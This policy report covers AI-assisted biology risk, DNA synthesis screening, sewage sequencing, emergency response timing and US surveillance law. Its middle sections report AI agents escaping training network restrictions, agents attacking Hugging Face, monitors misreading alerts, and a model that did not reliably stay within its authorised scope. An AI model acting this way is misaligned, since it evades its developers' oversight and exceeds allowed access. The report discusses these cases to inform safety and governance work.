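These physical checks matter more if AI is making the laboratory work easier. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial on this question, which randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use ordinary websites, while the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no other human guidance. Their tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus common in gene therapy.

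The main outcome was completing three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or raising it to about 17%. So few people finished that the trial would probably have missed a true doubling of the rate.

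Other measurements suggest a modest benefit. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, AI multiplied success on a typical task by an estimated 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

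One common explanation for the weak effect is that laboratory skill is hard to learn from text. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND studied the participants' conversations and found that the models' frequent incorrect advice was another reason, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. This makes the trial less reassuring about later models, because developers can reduce such errors more easily than they can give a novice manual skill.

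Unlike the trial's volunteers, a real group would have to obtain its own laboratory and materials, but it might include a trained biologist and have more than eight weeks.

Developers have planned for the upper end of the range by adding safeguards and restricting biological questions. That is consistent with the trial, which couldn't rule out substantial help to novices. But the developers' caution isn't evidence that newer models help novices.

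The evidence that AI helps specialists is clearer. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a 2026 project in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. Over six rounds of experiments, the cost of making a test protein fell from $698 to $422 per gram, though the laboratory still needed people to run it. In August, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported 16 working viruses with AI-designed genomes, all of which infect only bacteria.

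### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Biologists routinely order custom DNA online, much as an engineer might order a machined part. The customer sends a sequence of letters, and the supplier makes the molecule and posts it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls these suppliers one of the few chokepoints between digital knowledge of biology and the ability to use it. A careful supplier handles an order in four steps:

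1. It checks who the customer is and whether they have a plausible reason to work with this kind of material.
2. Software compares the sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
3. If the software finds a match, a specialist judges whether it matters and may ask the customer about the project.
4. The supplier fills, delays or refuses the order, and reports it to the authorities if the concern remains.

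Most matches are probably innocent, because vaccine developers and hospital laboratories need pieces of dangerous viruses, and harmless organisms share some of their genes with harmful ones. The customer check can help resolve these matches because it relies on different evidence. One phone call may be enough if the customer is an established vaccine laboratory, while an order from a company with no laboratory deserves a much closer look.

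Research published in *Science* in October 2025 found gaps in the screening software, and its developers issued updates before the paper appeared. Hindustan Times sensibly concludes that somebody has to keep paying for updates and check that suppliers install them.

### The law in the United States, the EU and Britain

Screening began as a voluntary practice. Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

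In 2024 the Biden administration made it a condition of federal research funding that recipients buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement policy within 90 days. The White House issued it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think tank. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. The 2024 rules started at 200.

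The main change is that suppliers can no longer simply declare that they comply. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards, verify the screening services, and test both services and suppliers with simulated suspicious orders. After a breach, a researcher can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the breach can count against their whole university.

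The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A new machine will have to refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy doesn't cover the many machines already in use. It only encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the old machines back, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese newspaper article based on reporting in *Science*.

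All of this takes effect in stages until October 2027, and NIST has no guaranteed budget for it. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have enough money to do so much work in so little time.

The largest gap is research without federal funding, which makes up an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Trump's 2025 executive order had aimed to cover this research, but the new policy only "encourages" suppliers to screen its DNA orders. A supplier that serves both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

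NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills into a law covering every supplier that sells to American or foreign customers. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law for the whole US market, partly because companies that screen orders now compete with others that avoid the expense. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who lead OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also supported mandatory screening in a June letter, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduces. Their support is useful, but they would have to do little themselves because DNA suppliers would do most of the work.

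The European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to a January 2026 brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)). The proposal will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. According to the brief, the British government had promised only to consider mandatory screening in the coming months.

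### How many suppliers screen

Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without saying so, and the count gives tiny firms the same weight as market leaders. The share of orders screened could therefore be much higher than that fraction, but an attacker would need only one supplier that screens poorly or not at all.

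No single government can close this gap, since China alone has about 34% of the world's suppliers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread because foreign suppliers want to keep selling to American customers. Suppliers without American customers would have less reason to change. ChinaTalk proposes adding screening to the agenda for US–China talks on AI, arguing that it is relatively easy to verify and that neither country has a strong reason to oppose it.

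The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). If the 90% applied to the companies that screen, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would meet an effective check about 72% of the time. That would be a serious obstacle, and a failed order could also give the police a lead. The remaining 28% would still be a large gap, because an attacker might need to succeed only once.

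Monrad and colleagues also want enough secrecy to stop an attacker from working out which suppliers have weak screening. This is reasonable, but researchers need to know which suppliers qualify, and the public needs some evidence that screening works. Independent testers could share detailed results with regulators and publish only averages.

### Sequencing everything in a sample

DNA screening can't stop someone who steals a pathogen or finds one in nature. The next chance to detect such an attack comes after release, when people are already infected.

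An ordinary laboratory test detects only a pathogen that someone has chosen in advance, so it would miss a virus nobody had thought to look for. In 2022, British laboratories found poliovirus in London's sewage because they routinely tested for it, although doctors reported no cases of paralysis in the city. Metagenomic sequencing can also detect unexpected pathogens because it reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample.

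A laboratory collects sewage from a treatment plant, waste water from aircraft or nasal swabs from volunteers at an airport. It extracts the genetic material, and a sequencing machine produces hundreds of millions of short fragments called reads. Software then filters out the reads it classifies as harmless and searches the rest for warning signs. These include a sequence that becomes more common each week, as a spreading virus would, and a sequence that looks engineered, perhaps because it joins pieces of genomes that don't normally occur together.

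Each sign has innocent explanations. Winter viruses spread every year, sewage is full of plant viruses from food, and laboratories release harmless engineered DNA. Analysts therefore need a second sample, a specific test for the suspicious sequence and a call to local hospitals before they alert the public.

The number of reads a laboratory can expect from a new virus is roughly

$$k = N\,a\,p$$

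Here $N$ is the total number of reads, $p$ is the share of the population newly infected that week, and $a$ measures how strongly infections show up in the sample. The value of $a$ varies greatly between viruses because people shed much more of some than of others into sewage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one read in ten million comes from the virus when 1% of a city was infected that week. Then $a$ is $10^{-5}$, and a laboratory that sequences a billion reads a week would get about 100 from the virus. If the software needs 100 reads to detect a growing sequence, it would raise the alarm once 10,000 people in a city of a million had been infected that week.

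A single read of an obviously engineered sequence might attract attention. If only 0.03% of the city, or 300 people, were infected that week, the laboratory would get three such reads on average and have a 95% chance of getting at least one.

### What an earlier warning is worth

At the start of an epidemic, infections grow exponentially. If they double every $T$ days, a warning that comes $d$ days earlier reduces the number of people infected by the time of the warning by a factor of

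$$2^{d/T}$$

If infections double every three days, a warning 21 days earlier comes seven doublings sooner, when there are $2^7 = 128$ times fewer infections. Officials would learn of the epidemic after 1,000 infections instead of 128,000. If infections double every seven days, the same warning would come when there are only eight times fewer infections. In either case, the advantage lasts only if officials act on the warning, for example by isolating patients or distributing protective equipment.

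The same growth determines the benefit of extra sequencing. The table continues the invented example, assuming that a billion reads cost $1,000, the alarm needs 100 reads from the virus, and infections double every three days.

| Reads per week | Sequencing cost per year | Newly infected that week when the alarm sounds | Warning gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $52,000 | 1% | – |
| 10 billion | $520,000 | 0.1% | 10 days |
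| 100 billion | $5.2 million | 0.01% | 20 days |

Each tenfold increase in spending buys another ten days. These costs cover only sequencing in one city, not staff or sample collection. Sequencing in fifty cities at the middle level of spending would cost $26 million a year, which is little compared with the cost of a pandemic but a lot for a health department that might never find anything.

Getting results faster can cost less than sequencing more. If a sample takes a week to reach the laboratory and produce a result, infections grow about fivefold in the meantime. Portable analysis might shorten that wait. The company Radical Numerics says its model can recognise natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to a report listed by Homeland Security Newswire.

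An outbreak that starts in an unmonitored town may grow large before it reaches a monitored city, which is a good reason to sample international travellers. Sewage sampling is a poor way to find an agent that doesn't spread between people. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 Americans and killed five, far too few to produce a growing signal across a city. Doctors are more likely to notice such an attack.

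### Privacy in sewage and in customer records

Officials can learn from a large city's pooled sewage that a virus is spreading, but not who has it. DNA screening covers far fewer people but reveals much more about each of them. A supplier knows the customer's name, employer and exact design, which may be unpublished and very valuable to a competitor. Under the new American policy, suppliers must keep screening records for at least eight years, and screening services will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. If most flagged orders are innocent, the FBI will collect the names of many vaccine and virus researchers. The harm would be small if the FBI deleted resolved cases quickly, but much larger if an old flag could affect someone's visa or security clearance.

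Sewage testing gives people less privacy when fewer of them contribute to the sample. In August 2020 the University of Arizona found the coronavirus in sewage from one student dormitory. It tested the people there and found two who were infected but had no symptoms. The quick response probably prevented further infections, but it also meant that a pooled sample had led to individual tests within days. A prison or an employer could use the same method to look for drugs, and a positive result from a building with 20 residents would put all of them under suspicion.

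Sequencing everything in a sample also picks up human DNA. City sewage mixes DNA from so many people that linking a fragment to one of them would usually be very hard. The risk of identifying someone is higher with sewage from a single household, and with nasal swabs, which contain a lot of human material from a few people. Laboratories can reduce this risk by deleting human sequences before they store or share the data, and by setting a minimum number of people for each sample.

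Investigating a real alarm requires more personal information than sewage monitoring provides, such as where particular people have been. After anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that the cases lay in a line downwind of a military plant.

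## What can be done after an alarm

A warning can prevent harm only if it leaves enough time to respond. In symbols,

$$L > V + D + A$$

Here $L$ is the lead time, $V$ the time to verify the warning, $D$ the time to decide on a response, and $A$ the time to carry it out. Because $A$ depends on the response, the same warning can come early enough for one response but too late for another.

Suppose an AI company's monitors flag an agent just as it starts copying a hospital's patient database, which will take four hours. Staff need an hour to confirm that the hospital hasn't authorised the copying, and closing the account takes five minutes. If they must also wait four hours for senior managers to approve the closure, the response takes just over five hours and the thief gets the whole database. If the engineer on duty can suspend the account herself, the response takes 65 minutes and the thief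 gets about a quarter of the database. Repairing the flaw in the hospital's software might take ten days, which is too slow to stop this theft but could prevent another.

The delays are longer with a dangerous model. Suppose a test suggests, 60 days before release, that a model could break into power companies' control systems. If the company takes 20 days to repeat the test, 10 to decide what to do and 60 to build safeguards, they would be ready 30 days after the release. Postponing the release takes only a day once managers have decided, and it gives the company time to finish the safeguards.

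That extra time is limited, because other developers will catch up. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind. If power companies need five months to repair their systems, that delay might or might not be long enough.

### The 20 September stop

Managers can shorten $D$ by making the decision in advance. Mehta proposes that a test result above a pre-declared threshold should automatically tighten a model's controls. OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind for its own research in August 2026. When monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

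The rule's first known failure came a month later. On 20 September an agent in training got round the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued until about two and a half hours after the contact. A strict 30-minute limit would have stopped it in under an hour. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, suggests why verification can go wrong. The monitors had underrated the seriousness of some similar cases, and some alerts were misread because the agent had not found the information it was looking for, which was taken as evidence that it had never got out.

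OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The control makes $A$ very short, but staff still have to read the alert correctly and give the order.

### Responses from mild to drastic

The times in this table are rough estimates, and assume that whoever gives the order has the legal power to do so.

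| Response | Who can order it | Speed | Can it be reversed? | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict an account | AI company | Seconds to hours | Yes | One customer loses service |
| Withdraw a feature | AI company, sometimes a regulator | Minutes to weeks | Yes | Every user of the feature loses it |
| Warn defenders | Anyone with the evidence | Minutes to days | Only by a correction | Wasted work, and less trust in the next warning |
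| Hold a release | Company leaders, sometimes a regulator | Hours to weeks | Yes | Lost revenue and delayed benefits |
| Stop a training run | The developer | Seconds to hours | Usually, from a saved copy | Idle chips and delayed research |
| Cut off compute | Cloud provider or government | Minutes to weeks | Usually | Unrelated services may fail |
| Use emergency powers | President or ministers | Hours to days | In law, but often slowly in practice | Many firms and people lose freedoms |

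A short stop is often worthwhile even on weak evidence. Suppose a training run uses 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, so a 30-minute stop costs $20,000. If a real breach would cause $2 million of avoidable damage, then under the rule $p > C_F/(C_F+C_M)$ the stop is worthwhile when the chance of a breach is above 1%. An 11-day stop would cost about $10.6 million and would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 84%. It therefore makes sense to stop briefly, investigate, and extend the stop only if the evidence gets stronger.

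A warning to defenders can't be taken back, and attackers can use it too. They can compare a repaired program with the old version to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the repair. People who find a flaw therefore usually tell the software's maker privately and publish the details later.

A cloud provider can easily cut off a developer's compute, but doing so is much harder when the developer owns its chips. In a January 2025 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested that industrial-scale AI chips could require weekly permission from several international bodies to keep running. The permission would apply to every chip or none, so that the bodies couldn't favour one country. He imagined using this in a crisis to reduce the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two. The scheme would require new hardware and very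 broad agreement, and a false alarm would stop a lot of harmless research.

Few emergency laws were written with AI in mind. A 1977 law lets the American president declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A 1934 law lets the president close or take over communications facilities in wartime or under threat of war. A court might not accept that either law covers an American company training a dangerous model in Texas. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is broader, since ministers can make temporary regulations against a serious threat to human welfare. Those regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them.

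Such time limits matter because states of emergency can persist. President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than 40 years later.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model has a complete copy, so the developer has no account to close and cannot force an update on users. A hosting site can delete the file and the developer can withdraw the licence, but copies will remain on private computers. If 10,000 people have the model and 99.9% of them delete it, ten people still have it, and any of them can share it again.

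Retraining can also remove safeguards inside the model. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse "unlearning". Publishing a safer version doesn't help much either, because an attacker can keep using the old one.

After a model's weights are published, removing the file makes the model harder to find, and cloud providers can refuse to run it, but neither step fully reverses publication. A developer in doubt can first offer the model through its own servers, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later. This delays access to the weights for researchers and for organisations that need to keep their data on their own machines.

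### The pauses and restricted releases of 2026

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. Its later *Path to Astra* gives 28 August as the date that hold ended. OpenAI's new monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the model activity it covered.

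The September escape happened anyway. OpenAI then paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, and had teams of AI agents attack its research environment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company had left a few services connected to the outside for jobs such as logging, and that the agents found flaws in almost all of them that gave limited internet access. So the pause led to repairs that the August work had missed.

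OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that there was no route to the internet "that agents could trivially exploit while concealing their activity". That wording doesn't exclude routes that are hard to exploit, and OpenAI wanted to resume training. The model involved in the September escape will not return to training. Other models now train offline with stored copies of web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI hasn't explained what improvements would justify reconnecting them.

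OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited it as an example of a model the company was holding back.

These were largely the company's own decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full "safety case", like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal.

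Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations in August and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, but said this decision was independent of any security incidents.

By December the companies were asking for common rules. OpenAI said its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It proposed shared limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities, and proof of adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a capability threshold. The proposal did not settle who would enforce these rules. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges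 that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold.

Restricting access is a less drastic way to let defenders use a dangerous capability before attackers have it. OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers stronger cyber capabilities to vetted defenders than to the public, and its Rosalind programme does something similar for life scientists. If defenders find a software flaw months before attackers could, the software's maker has time to fix it. But the benefit depends on who gets access. A large bank can probably pass the checks and employ people to use the model, while a small town's water company may need someone else to do the work.

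### What governments can compel

The European Union has the most direct power over released models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model and request that the provider reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model within the EU. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

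That could keep a closed model off the European market. It couldn't retrieve weights that people had already downloaded, and it would be much less useful against a model that a company used only inside its own laboratory in California. Gathering evidence and consulting the company would probably take weeks, too long to stop an attack already under way.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading American companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. It has had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when giving four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, one of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. The assessors can publish what they find, but ITPro does not report that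 they can stop a training run.

President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says it will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, religious organisations and others. Clayton has to develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* ("SI" is the administration's term for AI). In an emergency he would depend on powers that the president or other agencies already have, because writing plans doesn't give him authority to close a data centre.

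The Justice Department set up its own task force in November to work with him. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's targets as foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters. Prosecutors can compel evidence and bring charges, which helps most when a person is behind the harm. California sued OpenAI the same month, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Judges can order a company to change its conduct, but a lawsuit of this size usually takes months or years.

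No government can compel a rival power to stop. After a summit in September, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with regular talks, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel can carry a warning but can't oblige either side to act on it. If an American company's escaped agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an American attack. A prompt call with technical evidence could still make retaliation less likely, if the company had told Washington what happened and if Beijing believed the explanation.

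### Defences that need little surveillance

Some defences are already in place when an attack begins, so they work even if nobody gave a warning. They also don't require anyone to identify the attacker, and many help against ordinary crime and disease.

Software patches are the most familiar example, but they protect only the computers that install them. In March 2017 Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows. The WannaCry attack used that flaw 59 days later and disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts, according to the National Audit Office. That was enough time to install the patch, but the response was too slow. AI could help by writing and testing patches faster, and Bengio and colleagues make faster patching of critical infrastructure a research priority. Hospitals would still need to check that a patch didn't break their equipment.

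Avoiding the flaws in the first place is better. Many serious flaws arise when a program reads or writes the wrong part of memory, and some programming languages prevent most of these mistakes. Google reported that such errors fell from 76% of the security flaws in Android in 2019 to 24% in 2024, as its engineers wrote more new code in safer languages. Old power stations and water plants can't change as easily, so their operators also need backups and a way to run essential equipment by hand.

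Against an airborne pathogen, buildings can use ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each infected person infects 2.5 others, that 60% of infections occur in buildings with improved air, and that the improvement prevents 70% of those. Each person would then infect

$$2.5 \times (1 - 0.6 \times 0.7) = 1.45$$

others. The epidemic would still grow, but more slowly. If masks then prevented 35% of the remaining infections, the number would fall to 0.94 and the epidemic would shrink. The sensors for such a system need to measure only air quality, so nobody has to know who is in the room.

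Masks have to be available when people need them. The United States distributed tens of millions of respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced most of them when Covid-19 arrived. Stockpiles are easy to neglect because they seem useless in years without an emergency, and some of the contents expire.

### Buterin's argument and its limits

Buterin makes the general case for such technologies in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argues that when inventions make attacking easier, people need a powerful protector and may end up ruled by it. Inventions that make defending easier let people live safely without giving anyone so much control. He therefore wants societies to deliberately speed up defensive technology, such as better air filtering, vaccines and secure software. He calls this approach "d/acc" (the "d" is for defensive, decentralised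 or differential).

Research on societal adaptation leads to a similar recommendation. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi, Greaves and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling who can develop or use a capability becomes harder as it gets cheaper, so societies should also learn to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she urges governments to use that time to prepare. Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a separate area of AI safety research in 2026, because growing numbers of incidents showed prevention alone wasn't enough.

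One weakness of Buterin's argument is that many technologies help both attackers and defenders. A model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and vaccine research may reveal how a pathogen escapes immunity. He also accepts that defence might fail against a sufficiently powerful AI, which is partly why he later proposed a way to cut the world's compute.

Some attacks may also move faster than any response. The first Covid-19 vaccine authorised after completing large trials came about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and an international coalition now aims for 100 days. If infections doubled every three days without slowing, they would grow about ten-billion-fold in 100 days, so the virus would reach almost everyone before the vaccine did. If cleaner air and masks stretched the doubling time to 30 days, infections would grow only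 tenfold, and the vaccine could still save most people.

Air filters and masks can therefore make a slower defence useful against airborne attacks, but they do nothing about a pathogen in food. Decades of spending on missile defence have also not produced a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack. Governments rely instead on deterrence and on tracking the uranium and plutonium that a bomb needs, but a small group that wants to cause mass death may be impossible to deter.

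## What the law allows governments and companies to monitor

Whether monitoring is legal depends on who does it and what they monitor. The US Constitution restricts the police and other officials, but not a company that checks its own customers. An AI company can therefore scan every conversation on its service, although the FBI would probably need a warrant to demand even one. European privacy law restricts companies too, and requires the purpose of the monitoring to justify the intrusion.

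### Records that a company holds

The Fourth Amendment protects Americans' "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches. To search for evidence of a crime, police usually need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause and specify what they may search. Probable cause means a "fair probability" that the search will produce evidence. Judges have refused to put a number on that probability. But a flag with a precision of 0.08%, as in the example of the chatbot with 1.2 billion users, would surely not be enough by itself.

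Police need a warrant only if what they do counts as a search. Since 1967, a search has included any intrusion on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. In the 1970s the Supreme Court added the third-party doctrine, under which people lose that expectation in information they voluntarily give to a business. *United States v. Miller* (1976) applied the doctrine to a bank customer's cheques and deposit slips, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied it to the numbers a telephone subscriber dialled. The legal justification for the National Security Agency's bulk collection of call records relied on *Smith*.

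In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), five of the nine justices refused to extend the third-party doctrine to a week of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's mobile had used. Such records could reveal visits to homes, doctors and political offices, and modern life is difficult without carrying a phone that creates them. The justices left open whether police could obtain records covering a shorter period without a warrant.

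They answered that question on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a man stole $195,000 from a Virginia credit union, police obtained a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to identify phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google's Location History service recorded users' positions about every two minutes. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then a longer record of nine users' movements, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

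Six justices agreed that the police had conducted a search, even though they obtained only two hours of data and Chatrie had switched on the service himself. Elena Kagan wrote for five of them. Neil Gorsuch relied instead on property law, because he regarded the location record as a diary that belonged to Chatrie. Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett dissented.

The justices left the validity of the warrant to the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which was to decide whether there was probable cause for each of the three stages and whether the warrant described each one precisely enough. Two justices in the majority thought the second and third stages clearly failed, because the police chose whom to examine more closely without going back to a judge. *4th Circ. Told Geofence Warrant Doesn't Meet New Standards* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that by September the appeals court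 had been asked to hold the warrant unconstitutional.

Even that ruling might not help Chatrie. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that courts usually admit evidence if police relied in good faith on a warrant that later proves defective. Suing the police is difficult too. Legal 500's *When Does Smart Policing Become A Fourth Amendment Search?* (2026) reports that in September the Fourth Circuit held that officers conduct a search when they use a device that imitates a phone mast to locate a phone. It also reports that the officers were immune and their department owed no damages. Excluding evidence from a trial also does little to deter an agency that wants to prevent an attack and may never bring charges.

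Police can still search without a warrant when an emergency makes that reasonable, and the *Chatrie* majority said this could include a geofence search. Officers looking for someone who had released a pathogen an hour earlier could probably request data on phones near the release without first getting a warrant. The exception would not easily justify a permanent system that searched everyone's records in case an emergency arose.

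### Chat logs and cloud workloads after Chatrie

The decision covers only the location of mobile phones, so its consequences for AI conversations are a matter of inference. The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Draft Article* (2026) summarises three readings that the law professor Orin Kerr thinks lower courts could adopt:

- If the decision is about location, it adds no protection for a chat log.
- If it is about mobile phones, a conversation typed on a phone might have more protection than the same conversation typed on a laptop, which would be hard to defend.
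- If it is about private records that companies hold, chat logs would very probably qualify.

The broadest interpretation seems to fit Kagan's reasoning best. She compared Location History with emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. A conversation with a chatbot about an illness or a failing marriage is at least as private as a calendar. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* predicts that the more users treat material as their own, and the more it reveals about them, the more willing courts will be to protect it.

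Alito's dissent, however, places search histories "squarely within the third-party doctrine". A prosecutor could also argue that an email provider only carries a message to someone else, whereas an AI company's own system processes and answers the prompt, much as a bank processes a cheque. That distinction looks weaker after *Chatrie*, because Google also used the location data for its own business.

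The Fourth Amendment probably protects cloud customers' content but not their billing records. A customer's code, training data and model weights resemble documents stored on Google's servers. The number of chips it rents and the amount it pays resemble the bank records in *Miller*, and the justices did not overrule that case or *Smith*. The number of H100s a company used last month also doesn't reveal personal details, such as someone's visits to a doctor. Foreign customers abroad have even less protection because they generally can't rely on the Fourth Amendment.

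### When a company becomes a government agent

A company that searches its users' files for its own reasons does not violate the Fourth Amendment. If it is searching on the government's behalf, it becomes a government agent, and the search must meet the same constitutional standard as a police search.

The Supreme Court has never given a clear test for when a company that conducts a search is acting as a government agent. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025, *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*) describes how the appeals courts differ. Some ask whether officials knew about the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help them or to serve its own ends. Others treat the company as an agent if it performed a public function, the government compelled the search, or the two cooperated closely enough.

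Most of the cases concern child sexual abuse images. Federal law requires companies to report the images they find but not to search for them, so courts have usually treated the scanning as a private search. In 2021 one appeals court accepted Facebook's bare statement that it had "an independent business purpose". AI companies could make the same claim about scanning for biological weapons, since they want to enforce their own rules and avoid lawsuits.

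A law that ordered AI companies to scan every conversation would make this claim much harder to defend. If judges decided that the companies were acting as government agents, they might exclude the evidence or rule the whole programme unconstitutional. Legislators who want usable evidence therefore have a reason to encourage scanning without requiring it. Voluntary scanning would also leave the public with less say over how companies do it.

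Police need a warrant to search much further than a company already has. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit ruled against officers who had opened, without a warrant, images that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had viewed. Two other appeals courts have allowed such searches, partly because the software had matched the files to known illegal images, so opening them revealed little new information.

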